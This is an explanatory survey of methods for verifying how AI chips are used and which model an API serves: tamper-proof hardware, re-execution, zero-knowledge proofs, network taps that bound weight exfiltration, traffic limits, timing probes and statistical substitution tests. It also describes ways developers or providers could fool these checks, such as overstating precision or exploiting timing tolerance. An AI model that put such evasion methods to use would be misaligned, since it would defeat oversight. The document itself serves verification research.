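The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers their readings weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. The flexHEG enclosure is meant to resist tampering, even by a state. If anyone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

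Nobody has built a flexHEG chip that meets this standard. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The slowdown from passing all traffic through a second processor is unknown. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Chips already in data centres would have to be replaced or verified another way.

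The design also creates a new source of power over AI developers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip whose owner had not installed a firmware update for, say, three months. Whoever controlled the updates could then shut down a rival's data centre. As one safeguard, Baker and colleagues recommend that any verification tool that can also enforce rules should require several parties to approve each enforcement action.

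### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier can check declared training on existing chips by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes. It also commits to the code, the order of the training data and the random numbers it used. The verifier chooses some segments between checkpoints at random. A trusted cluster reruns each segment from its starting checkpoint on the same data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

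This procedure is particularly useful for catching overstated declarations. The developer in the example could make its accounts balance by declaring a fake run as large as its secret one. But it is hard to fabricate checkpoints that follow from one another under the declared training procedure without doing the training. If a tenth of the declared segments are fake, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

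The segments have to be short. A trusted cluster of 200 chips, a hundredth the size of the developer's, would take about 100 hours to repeat one hour of work. It would need 125 days to repeat thirty one-hour segments, but about ten days to repeat thirty five-minute segments.

A more careful developer would cheat by submitting real work and overstating how much computation it took. It might declare a job at 16-bit precision, run it faster at 8-bit, and use the time saved for something else. The 8-bit run would produce slightly different numbers, but the verifier would notice only if it repeated the work exactly enough. The developer might also declare the same computation twice under different names. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

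Repeating a computation exactly is difficult even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so a sum can depend on the order of addition, and a GPU's many cores may finish in a different order each time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Developers often also split each layer of a larger model across several chips, and existing settings that make the results exactly repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%.

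Developers will also worry about theft, since the trusted cluster needs the weights and the training data. The usual proposal is a small cluster that both sides can guard, possibly inside the developer's own building. Its operators would report only whether each segment matched.

### A proposal for zero-knowledge proofs of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would not need the trusted cluster, but nobody has built it. Before training, the developer would publish a hash that commits it to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the developer's chips would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and separate devices would hash the traffic between servers.

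The auditor would then choose a training step and a random selection of values within it. The developer would repeat that step on its own GPUs and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the selected values follow from the committed ones by the declared arithmetic. Because the proof covers only the selected values, it could require much less computation than a proof of the whole computation. With 4,605 values selected, a deviation affecting at least 1% of the step's values would go undetected with a probability of about 10^-20. Each proof would also include a running total of FLOP, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total exceeded its announced limit.

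Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that their protocol would slow training by a single-digit percentage, although their table gives a range of about 2 to 10%. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. Neither figure comes from a working system, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that failing to produce one would force them to redesign the protocol.

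The blueprint covers only the initial training of dense models, which use every weight in every step. Many leading models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which the blueprint leaves for later. The running total also limits only the declared run, so the verifier would still have to account for the remaining capacity.

### Network taps

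A verifier can concentrate on what leaves a cluster instead of reconstructing everything the cluster computed, because a secret training run is of little use if its results can't get out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes isolating the computing nodes so that all their traffic passes through one monitored point. A device there records hashes of the encrypted traffic. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

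The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less information the developer could have hidden in it. If the computation assigns probability p to a token, that token contains −log2(p) bits of unexplained information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, and a token that the computation predicts with certainty carries none.

Suppose a cluster sends out 100,000 tokens per second. Unchecked, they could carry the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, about 810 GB at 16-bit precision, out of the cluster in 44 days. If checks limited the unexplained information to 0.01 bits per token, this would take about 200 years. But that leak would still amount to nearly 11 MB a day, more than ten novels' worth of plain text. The method is therefore much better at keeping a secret model inside a cluster than at blocking short answers from that model.

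*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the equipment in more detail. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published it as a draft to invite criticism. In his system, taps on the network cables hash the passing data without interpreting it, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The developer keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

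When the verifier later selects some hashes, the developer loads the matching data into a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre. Three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, reassemble the data, repeat the computation and compare their conclusions. The facility releases only a brief result, and only once the clusters agree. If the developer can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, since a hardware fault could also be responsible.

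The system doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, which matters because nobody knows how to make one. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

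He gets around this by letting each side check the other's devices. The developer worries that the verifier's tap will leak secrets, so a fibre splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends out. The developer calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, and any difference shows that the tap sent something else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses, so the developer receives the signal and retransmits it with its own equipment. The developer could then change the hashes on the way, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device for comparison.

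Each side has to trust only its own processors and the splitters. The simplest splitters are pairs of fibres with their glass cores fused together. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope. Neither side has to trust the AI chips that repeat the work, because the verifier gives them the inputs but not the answer that the developer claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not copy that answer.

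All this depends on the taps covering every route by which data can leave the cluster. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to rule out hidden cables and radio signals. Some components also don't exist yet, including a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits instead of software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. A demonstration would not show that the design can withstand attacks by a state that has practised on its own copy.

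Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. For inference, the monitored area can be as small as a few hundred chips, which exchange relatively little data with the outside. A large training run may need one monitored area around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster internal links.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another option is to make unexplained capacity less useful. In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data and then exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. Copies that answer customers' questions don't need to exchange anything. Limiting traffic between groups of chips should therefore make large-scale training impractically slow while still permitting inference.

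In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would require each group of chips to exchange roughly 10^11 bytes per second, compared with about 10^6 for inference. They then tested the idea on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
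| Ordinary training of two small models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB per second on average |

The proposed limit of 1 MB per second is higher than the traffic from any of the inference workloads tested. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds it and would need an exception. The low-communication test used DiLoCo, in which each server trains by itself for many steps (500 in this test) before the servers combine their results. This reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts of traffic still set off the alarm.

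A hard limit on transfer speed would have a different effect from an alarm. At 1 MB per second, those 100 GB would take about 28 hours to transfer, a minor delay that would hardly stop anyone from training a small model. For a 405-billion-parameter model, a single exchange of 810 GB would take more than nine days, so a 90-day run could fit in fewer than ten exchanges. Better compression or training methods that require even less communication would weaken the limit.

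The limit doesn't prevent training within one group of chips, but small groups are slow. At the speed in the worked example, 72 chips would need about 11 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own version as trivially easy to fool, because the monitoring software runs on the developer's machines and the developer could alter its reports. A serious version would need separate, protected hardware on every link. They also tested it on only four chips, with small models. The results support the claim that ordinary training and inference produce very different traffic, but they provide little evidence of how well the limit would work against a capable opponent.

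Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for this method, and they did not test it. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and a smaller amount of conventional training then adjusts the weights. Most of the work is inference, so its traffic may look much like that of a service with many customers.

Software that classifies workloads might not distinguish answers generated for customers from those generated for reinforcement learning. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. A customer's answer leaves the cluster in response to an incoming request, whereas an answer generated for reinforcement learning goes to the machines that update the weights. A traffic limit can't distinguish the two, but a verifier could with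 taps that record both requests and answers.

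## Making chips show that they are occupied

In a proof of effort, a verifier takes up the chips' capacity instead of reconstructing what they did. It sends a chip a task that needs a known amount of computation and times the answer. If a correct answer arrives promptly, the chip probably had little capacity left for anything else.

Proof of work began as a defence against spam. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to compute something moderately hard, so that sending a million messages would take a large amount of computation while sending one would take very little. Bitcoin later used the same principle to decide who adds the next block of transactions to its ledger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that if an owner declares that its AI chips are mining cryptocurrency,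 the proofs of work they produce can confirm it.

A proof of effort is a costly signal that consumes compute. A developer whose chips are idle loses little more than electricity by running the verifier's tasks, whereas one that is secretly training a model on them has to slow or stop the training. But the tasks also displace any legitimate work the chips are doing.

### Four kinds of probe

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four probes that the team built and tested on two NVIDIA chips, an older T4 and an H100. They assumed that the verifier might not be able to trust either the GPU or the computer it is installed in, and so could rely only on whether the answer to a probe was correct and how long it took. They also ran language models alongside each probe on the same chip to see how much the answers slowed down.

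In a hash puzzle, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip searches for a second number that makes the hash of the two together fall below a target. No known method beats trying candidates until one works, but the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function that needs a lot of memory, about 1 MB for each of the chip's parallel threads. On the T4, running a small language model that used about 2 GB of memory delayed the solutions moderately, and a 9 GB model delayed them more.

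One late solution means very little, because the search depends on luck. If the chip tries R candidates per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average solution takes 1/(Rp) seconds, but an honest chip will take more than three times the average in about 5% of cases. The verifier therefore has to add up the times for many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues derive a limit for the total time of n puzzles, ignoring network delay:

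limit = χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2Rp)

Here α is the false-alarm rate the verifier will tolerate, and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. With 20 puzzles and α = 5%, the limit is about 1.39 times the average total. A chip that gave half its capacity to the puzzles would still pass about 7% of the time, and one that held back a tenth would pass 87% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching a chip that held back 5%, at the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would need about 4,100 solutions.

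Sequential delay functions remove most of this randomness. The verifier sends a starting number g, and the chip squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain. The chip returns the result with a short proof, which the verifier can check without repeating the squarings. A single chain would leave most of a GPU unused, so Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 at once. The times on the T4 clustered tightly and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings, so the verifier needs far fewer answers than with hash puzzles.

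Language models running on the same chip also delayed these answers. But the squaring uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, while over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication, which runs mainly on specialized units called tensor cores. A late answer suggests that something else is using the general-purpose cores, so a hidden job that relied mostly on the tensor cores might delay the answers less.

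The verifier can occupy the tensor cores by making matrix multiplication the task. The chip generates two random-looking matrices from the verifier's seed, multiplies them and hashes the product, then repeats this with new matrices until a hash falls below the target. On the H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so each multiplication required about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. Larger language models caused longer delays because they also use the tensor cores. The time to a solution again depends on luck, so the verifier needs many solutions.

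The verifier can check a claimed product C of matrices A and B without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. A wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each test, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. The five tests take about one two-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to repeat the multiplication. Rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the chip has done the multiplication properly, so the verifier has to allow a small difference or require exact integer arithmetic.

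The last probe tests whether data is in the chip's own memory. The verifier first has the chip store a large block of random data (60 GB in the H100 test). At unpredictable moments, it sends fresh random numbers, and the chip has to compute hashes that depend on both the numbers and the block. If the owner has moved the block into the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower connection. In 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to separate. The difference was still visible when the verifier tested the chip remotely. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model that did not fit beside the block, part of the block spilled into the server's memory and the answers came late.

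Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' overhead over ten minutes while a language model ran. The three computing probes ran continuously, which noticeably increased power use and reduced the number of tokens the model produced per second. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on either. Its main drawback is the amount of memory it occupies. A 60 GB block leaves about 20 GB on a standard H100, enough for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision but not for the large models that most developers want to serve.

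The researchers describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs. They report no rates of false alarms or missed cheating, and they did not set the time limits a verifier would have to enforce. An answer can be late because the network is slow, because the chip has slowed down to avoid overheating, or because the chip is doing declared work. Timing alone can't distinguish a permitted model from a hidden one, so the probes are much easier to interpret on chips that are supposed to be idle.

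The owner might also pass a task to a different chip. The task's memory and tensor-core requirements make it slow to complete on an ordinary processor, but Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could use another GPU of the same model. If the verifier tested chips one at a time, a few spare GPUs could answer for thousands. To prevent this, the verifier would have to challenge the whole fleet at once or give every chip a different block of data to store.

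### What a timing tolerance leaves over

Even an ideal probe needs some tolerance. Suppose a verifier sends puzzles continuously to all 20,000 chips from the previous section's example. To avoid accusing honest owners, it accepts any chip that runs at 95% of full speed or more. The remaining 5% of capacity is equivalent to 1,000 chips. The table uses the same speed as the earlier example, 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

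| Tolerance | Spare capacity | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 chips | 4 years |
| 5% | 1,000 chips | 289 days |
| 10% | 2,000 chips | 145 days |
| 20% | 4,000 chips | 72 days |

A developer with 20,000 chips could withdraw 1,000 of them for a hidden job instead of using a small share of every chip's time. If it divided their puzzles among the other 19,000, each puzzle would progress at 95% of the expected speed. This works for hash puzzles and matrix multiplication because different chips can make attempts independently. A small tolerance for slow progress on each chip can therefore free a usable cluster in a large fleet.

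### Filling the memory

A proposal from December 2025 would fill almost all of a chip's memory, leaving little room for another model. It is designed for a scenario in which rival states have agreed to pause AI development but want to keep running approved models on their chips. The first step is to verify that a chip is doing nothing.

In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill 99% of a chip's memory and asks for it back at the end of the period. Random data can't be compressed, so an owner with no other storage could not have used the space for much else. But real owners have other storage, and could keep the data on a disk in the meantime. Sending the data would also take more than 13 minutes for an 80 GB chip at 0.1 GB per second.

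In a more practical version, the verifier sends a short seed instead of the data. The chip expands the seed into a block that fills its memory, using a function so slow that the chip couldn't recreate a missing part in time to answer the verifier's later challenges. The verifier then sends a rapid series of new seeds, each requiring a quick calculation over the whole block. If the owner had deleted part of the block, the chip would answer late. Moving the block to disk would not help much, because an H100 can read 80 GB from its memory in about 0.03 seconds but would need roughly 8 seconds to read it from a disk.

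Nobody has shown that this works on a real H100. The server's main processor might do part of the calculation, which would leave the GPU with free capacity. Allowing only one approved model to run is much harder. The proposal would scramble the memory and give the owner a program that performed only the permitted computation, obfuscated so that the owner could not read its workings. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for this.

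The proposer also doubts that the problem is well motivated, because the states have a simpler alternative. They could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each one to run an agreed model. If the aim is only to keep chips switched off, inspectors can check whether the building is using a lot of power and cooling. These objections seem right for a pause. Memory filling would be more useful if states refused to move their chips abroad or to let foreign technicians touch them.

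### Useful work and verifiable work

The computing probes are also expensive because they discard the results of their work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) lists the cheapest H100 on the marketplace vast.ai at $1.47 an hour in May 2026. At that price, occupying 20,000 H100s for a day would use about $700,000 of chip time. The cost would be much lower if work that somebody wanted anyway could serve as proof that the chips are occupied.

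Making proof of work useful has been a goal since Dwork and Naor wrote in their original paper that it would be exciting if the computation served some additional purpose. This is difficult because the person doing the work chooses the problem and may choose an easy one. A 2017 scheme let people choose their own problems, but it required so much extra computation that its inventors later withdrew the claim that the work was useful.

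Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, propose a method for the operation that dominates AI computing. The owner chooses two matrices, A and B, which could come from a language model it is running. A hash of these matrices and a fresh seed determines two noise matrices, E and F, and the chip computes

(A + E)(B + F)

The owner wants AB, so it has to subtract the terms that the noise added. With ordinary random noise, this would take two more full multiplications, and a cheat who didn't want the result could skip them. Komargodski and Weinstein therefore make each n × n noise matrix the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix, with r smaller than n. Removing the noise then takes on the order of n²r steps, compared with n³ for the full multiplication.

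Because the noise is simple, an owner could also cheat by setting A and B to zero, leaving only the product EF, which takes little work to compute. To prevent this, the proof uses the intermediate results instead of the final product. The chip divides the matrices into blocks of r × r numbers and computes each block of the answer as a running sum of block products. It hashes the running sums along the way, and any of these hashes can win if it falls below the target. Matrices with 8,192 rows and columns and r = 64 produce about 2.1 million running sums. Each depends on blocks that look random because of the noise, so multiplying zeros should take as much work as multiplying real data, though this is an unproved conjecture.

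Komargodski and Weinstein timed their program on five matrix multiplications from Llama and DeepSeek models, using 8-bit integers. It took 8 to 34% longer than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Compared with the routine in the serving program vLLM, it took between 32% less time and 22% more. Their program does extra work, so where it was faster, it probably handled matrices of that shape better than vLLM's routine did. The comparison with cuBLAS is the better guide to how much time the proof adds.

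The proof shows that a chip multiplied matrices, whether or not the result was useful. If zeros take as much effort as real data, nobody gains an advantage by choosing one over the other, so someone else has to establish that the work was useful.

### The Pearl network

Pearl is a cryptocurrency based on this method. It launched on 27 April 2026, according to the mining-industry publication Hashrate Index. Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, partnered with Pearl and said that GPUs could earn coins "at no additional cost" while training or running models.

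Basu tested whether the miners were doing any AI work. He first generated 20 proofs from random matrices, and all passed Pearl's verification program at a reduced difficulty. He then wrote his own mining software, which also used random matrices, and a mining pool (a group of miners who share rewards) accepted 44 of its results. This was expected, since the protocol's designers say that miners choose their own matrices, and Pearl's sample mining code generates them at random.

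Basu's findings suggest that the dominant mining program does not run AI models. He searched the text inside the program and found thousands of terms related to matrix multiplication and mining, but none related to common software for running AI models. While mining, the program used 2.7 to 3.7 GB of GPU memory, whereas he would expect 16 to 40 GB for language-model inference with matrices of that size. Miners also have a financial reason to leave out the AI work, which he estimates would reduce their mining speed by 10 to 30%.

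He concludes that the whole network performs no useful AI computation, while using as much computing capacity as 320,000 RTX 3090 graphics cards and about 112 megawatts of power. His evidence that none of the computation is useful is weaker than his wording suggests. His sample of 8,012 machines came from a single pool with about 21% of the network's capacity, and he inferred what they were running from the mining program, not from the machines themselves. He acknowledges that a text search is not conclusive, because programmers can remove or disguise the terms he searched for. The findings strongly support the claim that Pearl pays for useless work, and they make it likely that most miners do little else.

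Hashrate Index says that most of the "useful work" is inference nobody bought. Together AI sells a discounted service linked to Pearl, but Basu argues that the company's own GPUs do the inference and that income from the coins only subsidizes the price.

Checking whether the numbers look like those in a real model would not solve the problem. Basu compared random matrices of the kind miners use with simulated model weights and found that a simple statistical test could tell them apart. But when he drew the random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution instead, they were similar enough to the weights to pass a basic version of the test, and this took almost no extra work.

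Pearl also shows how a verifier could set a time limit too loosely. On the same RTX 3090 card, Basu's mining program reached only 87% of the speed of the dominant one. If a verifier had based the limit on the slower program, an owner with the faster one would have had 13% of its capacity free, even before the verifier added any tolerance. Across 20,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 2,600 of them being free.

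Komargodski and Weinstein's method would let a developer prove its computing effort while doing its normal work. A verifier could use the number of winning hashes to estimate how much matrix multiplication the chips had done, although the multiplications would take 8 to 34% longer. A secret training run would produce equally valid proofs, so to tell it from declared work, the verifier would also need evidence of where the matrices came from. For example, it could check them against a published hash of the declared model's weights.

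## Testing from outside which model answers

Checking a provider's weights against a published hash requires the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can at best compare the returned text with what the named model would have written, and must first decide which differences count as a different model.

### What counts as the same model

The table shows whether four changes count as substitution under four definitions, from the loosest to the strictest.

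| Change by the provider | Family and size | Exact weights, apart from rounding | Weights at a stated precision | Weights, precision and system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model in place of a 70-billion one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fine-tuned copy (one trained further on new data) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An 8-bit copy in place of a 16-bit one | No | No | Yes | Yes |
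| An added system prompt | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers differ on what counts as the genuine model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) accepts a 32-bit or 16-bit copy of the weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also accepts some 8-bit and 4-bit copies, along with common sampling settings and a default system prompt. A provider that serves an 8-bit copy could therefore be honest by the second definition but not the first. Naming a model's family and size doesn't always identify the version either, since Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are the same size. Customers who care about these differences should specify what they want in the contract, because a test can't establish what the seller promised.

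### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. In principle, a tester could set the temperature to zero and compare the service's answers word for word with those of a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two open models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched their own. They attribute this to small differences in how chips and serving software do the arithmetic.

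Testers therefore compare whole sets of answers. They collect answers from a trusted copy of the model, which can be their own download of an open model or the developer's official API for a closed one. They then send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and calculate a test statistic that measures how much the two sets differ. Because two sets from the same model also differ somewhat by chance, the testers compare the trusted copy with itself many times and set a threshold that only a chosen share of these comparisons exceeds. This share, often 5%, is the false-alarm rate. A service fails if its statistic is above the threshold.

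### Model Equality Testing

The statistic that Gao and colleagues use starts by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k is the average count, then

statistic = k(trusted, trusted) + k(service, service) − 2 × k(trusted, service)

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and an answer from the service also agree at 12 on average, the statistic is zero. If they agree at only 10, it is 4.

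Gao and colleagues ran their simulations on 250 text continuations, an average of ten for each of 25 fragments of Wikipedia text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4% across models they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their output's wording). The test was much worse at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one. It caught every swap between different models except for some within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters.

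"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies in summer 2024, all serving Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit copy of Meta's published weights in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than $1. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. But they were also less varied than the original's, and a change in sampling settings could cause that without any change of model.

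A pass is also inconclusive. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded the company, though the researchers say they did not share the work with it before publication.) Zhang and colleagues used the same test in their audit of shadow APIs, as a check on their fingerprinting results. It flagged one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, as the fingerprinting had, but they warn that a pass does not certify a service as faithful.

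### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing repeats each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary questions from real users.

The trusted copy ranks every possible next token by its probability. For each token in the service's answer, the tester looks up this rank and takes its logarithm, and the average is the answer's score. The tester then scores 100 of the trusted copy's own answers to the same prompt and records r, the share that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After n prompts, the tester sorts the values and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest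 value:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The test statistic is large when the values bunch together instead of spreading out evenly. With 100 prompts, the test needs only 100 queries to the service but 10,000 answers from the trusted copy, so it works only for models testers can run themselves.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 queries each and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the average detection rate as the share of substituted answers rises from 0 to 100%.

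| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma-2-9B | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| 4-bit Mistral-7B | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| 8-bit copies of the same three models | 4.9–13.2% | 4.3–15.8% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that disables safety rules | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

Neither test flagged 8-bit Gemma or Mistral much more often than it raised false alarms. On commercial services, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on a different chip.

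The two tests gave different results for Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, and the rank-based test in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged it in only 21% of trials, so most of the earlier flags were due to a formatting difference.

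### Compressed copies

Cai and colleagues also found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting compressed copies of a model. They trained classifiers to distinguish the original from its 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same method when the models were entirely different.

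Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% on school mathematics problems, and its 8-bit copy scored 87.5%. On graduate-level science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on the setting.

When Cai and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 8-bit copies of smaller models, it detected less than 20% of them. The original study's median detection rate of 77.4% also covers watermarks and 4-bit copies, so it is a poor guide to how well the test detects any particular 8-bit copy. The test worked better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only when the compressed copy generated most of the answers. When the copy generated 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

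Log probabilities are a stronger signal than text because they respond to small changes in the weights. But they also vary somewhat with the chip and the serving software, and a provider can stop returning them.

### Substituting only some of the answers

How much partial substitution helps a dishonest provider depends on whether single answers can give the substitute away. Suppose half of the substitute's answers contain something that the genuine model practically never writes. If the provider sends a share ε of requests to the substitute, each query has a chance of ε/2 of exposing it. By the spot-check formula, a 95% chance of at least one such answer takes about

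ln(20) / (ε/2) ≈ 6/ε queries

If no single answer is conclusive, the tester has to detect a shift in an average score. Suppose the substitute's average differs from the genuine model's by half a standard deviation. The service's average then shifts by only ε/2 standard deviations, while the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. For 95% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester needs about

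[(1.645 + 1.645) / (ε/2)]² ≈ 43.3/ε² queries

| Share of answers substituted | Queries if single answers can expose it | Queries if only the average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 43 |
| 25% | 24 | 693 |
| 10% | 60 | 4,330 |
| 5% | 120 | 17,300 |
| 1% | 600 | 433,000 |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) derives both growth rates and presents evidence that many pairs of commercial models belong in the column that needs fewer queries. The method asks a service for random digits, because each model's choices have characteristic biases. For a typical pair, distinguishing a mixed service from an honest one took about 8 queries when the substitute wrote 40% of the answers and 64 when it wrote 5%. A stricter version with 80 queries caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs,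 in which the models were close relatives or the claimed model had no distinctive pattern. A provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a close relative.

*KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It reports the smallest share of requests that had to be substituted for the test to detect the substitution 95% of the time. With two rounds of queries, that share was 22% when Kimi-K2 stood in for a Gemini model and 55% when GLM-5 stood in for Claude Sonnet.

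### Differences between honest services

Honest providers also differ from one another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, apparently because of differences in quantization and low-level software. A test that treats every measurable difference as fraud would flag a large part of the market as fraudulent.

Mei and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that each of 16 to 19 accepted configurations exceeds it at most 5% of the time. The configurations include various temperatures and precisions, a system prompt, and penalties for repetition. This makes the test fairer but less sensitive. With such a threshold and 200 requests, their adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers with short replies from a closely related model.

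Their own test scores each answer by how improbable its tokens are under the claimed model. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that still look very unusual. In one setting, a service failed if it had more than 7 such answers out of 200.

When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the main substitutes 33 to 100% of the time. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints classed as honest in the study, and an audit cost under 16 cents in API charges. When one version of Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in longer answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

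The test's results depend heavily on the choice of accepted configurations. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers.

### An auditor who prepares the models in advance

An auditor can get much clearer results by preparing the models before the provider offers them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SUMMARK, which puts a hidden signal in the reasoning summary, a short explanation that some services display alongside the answer. The method defines identity by family and size, so an 8-bit copy counts as the same model.

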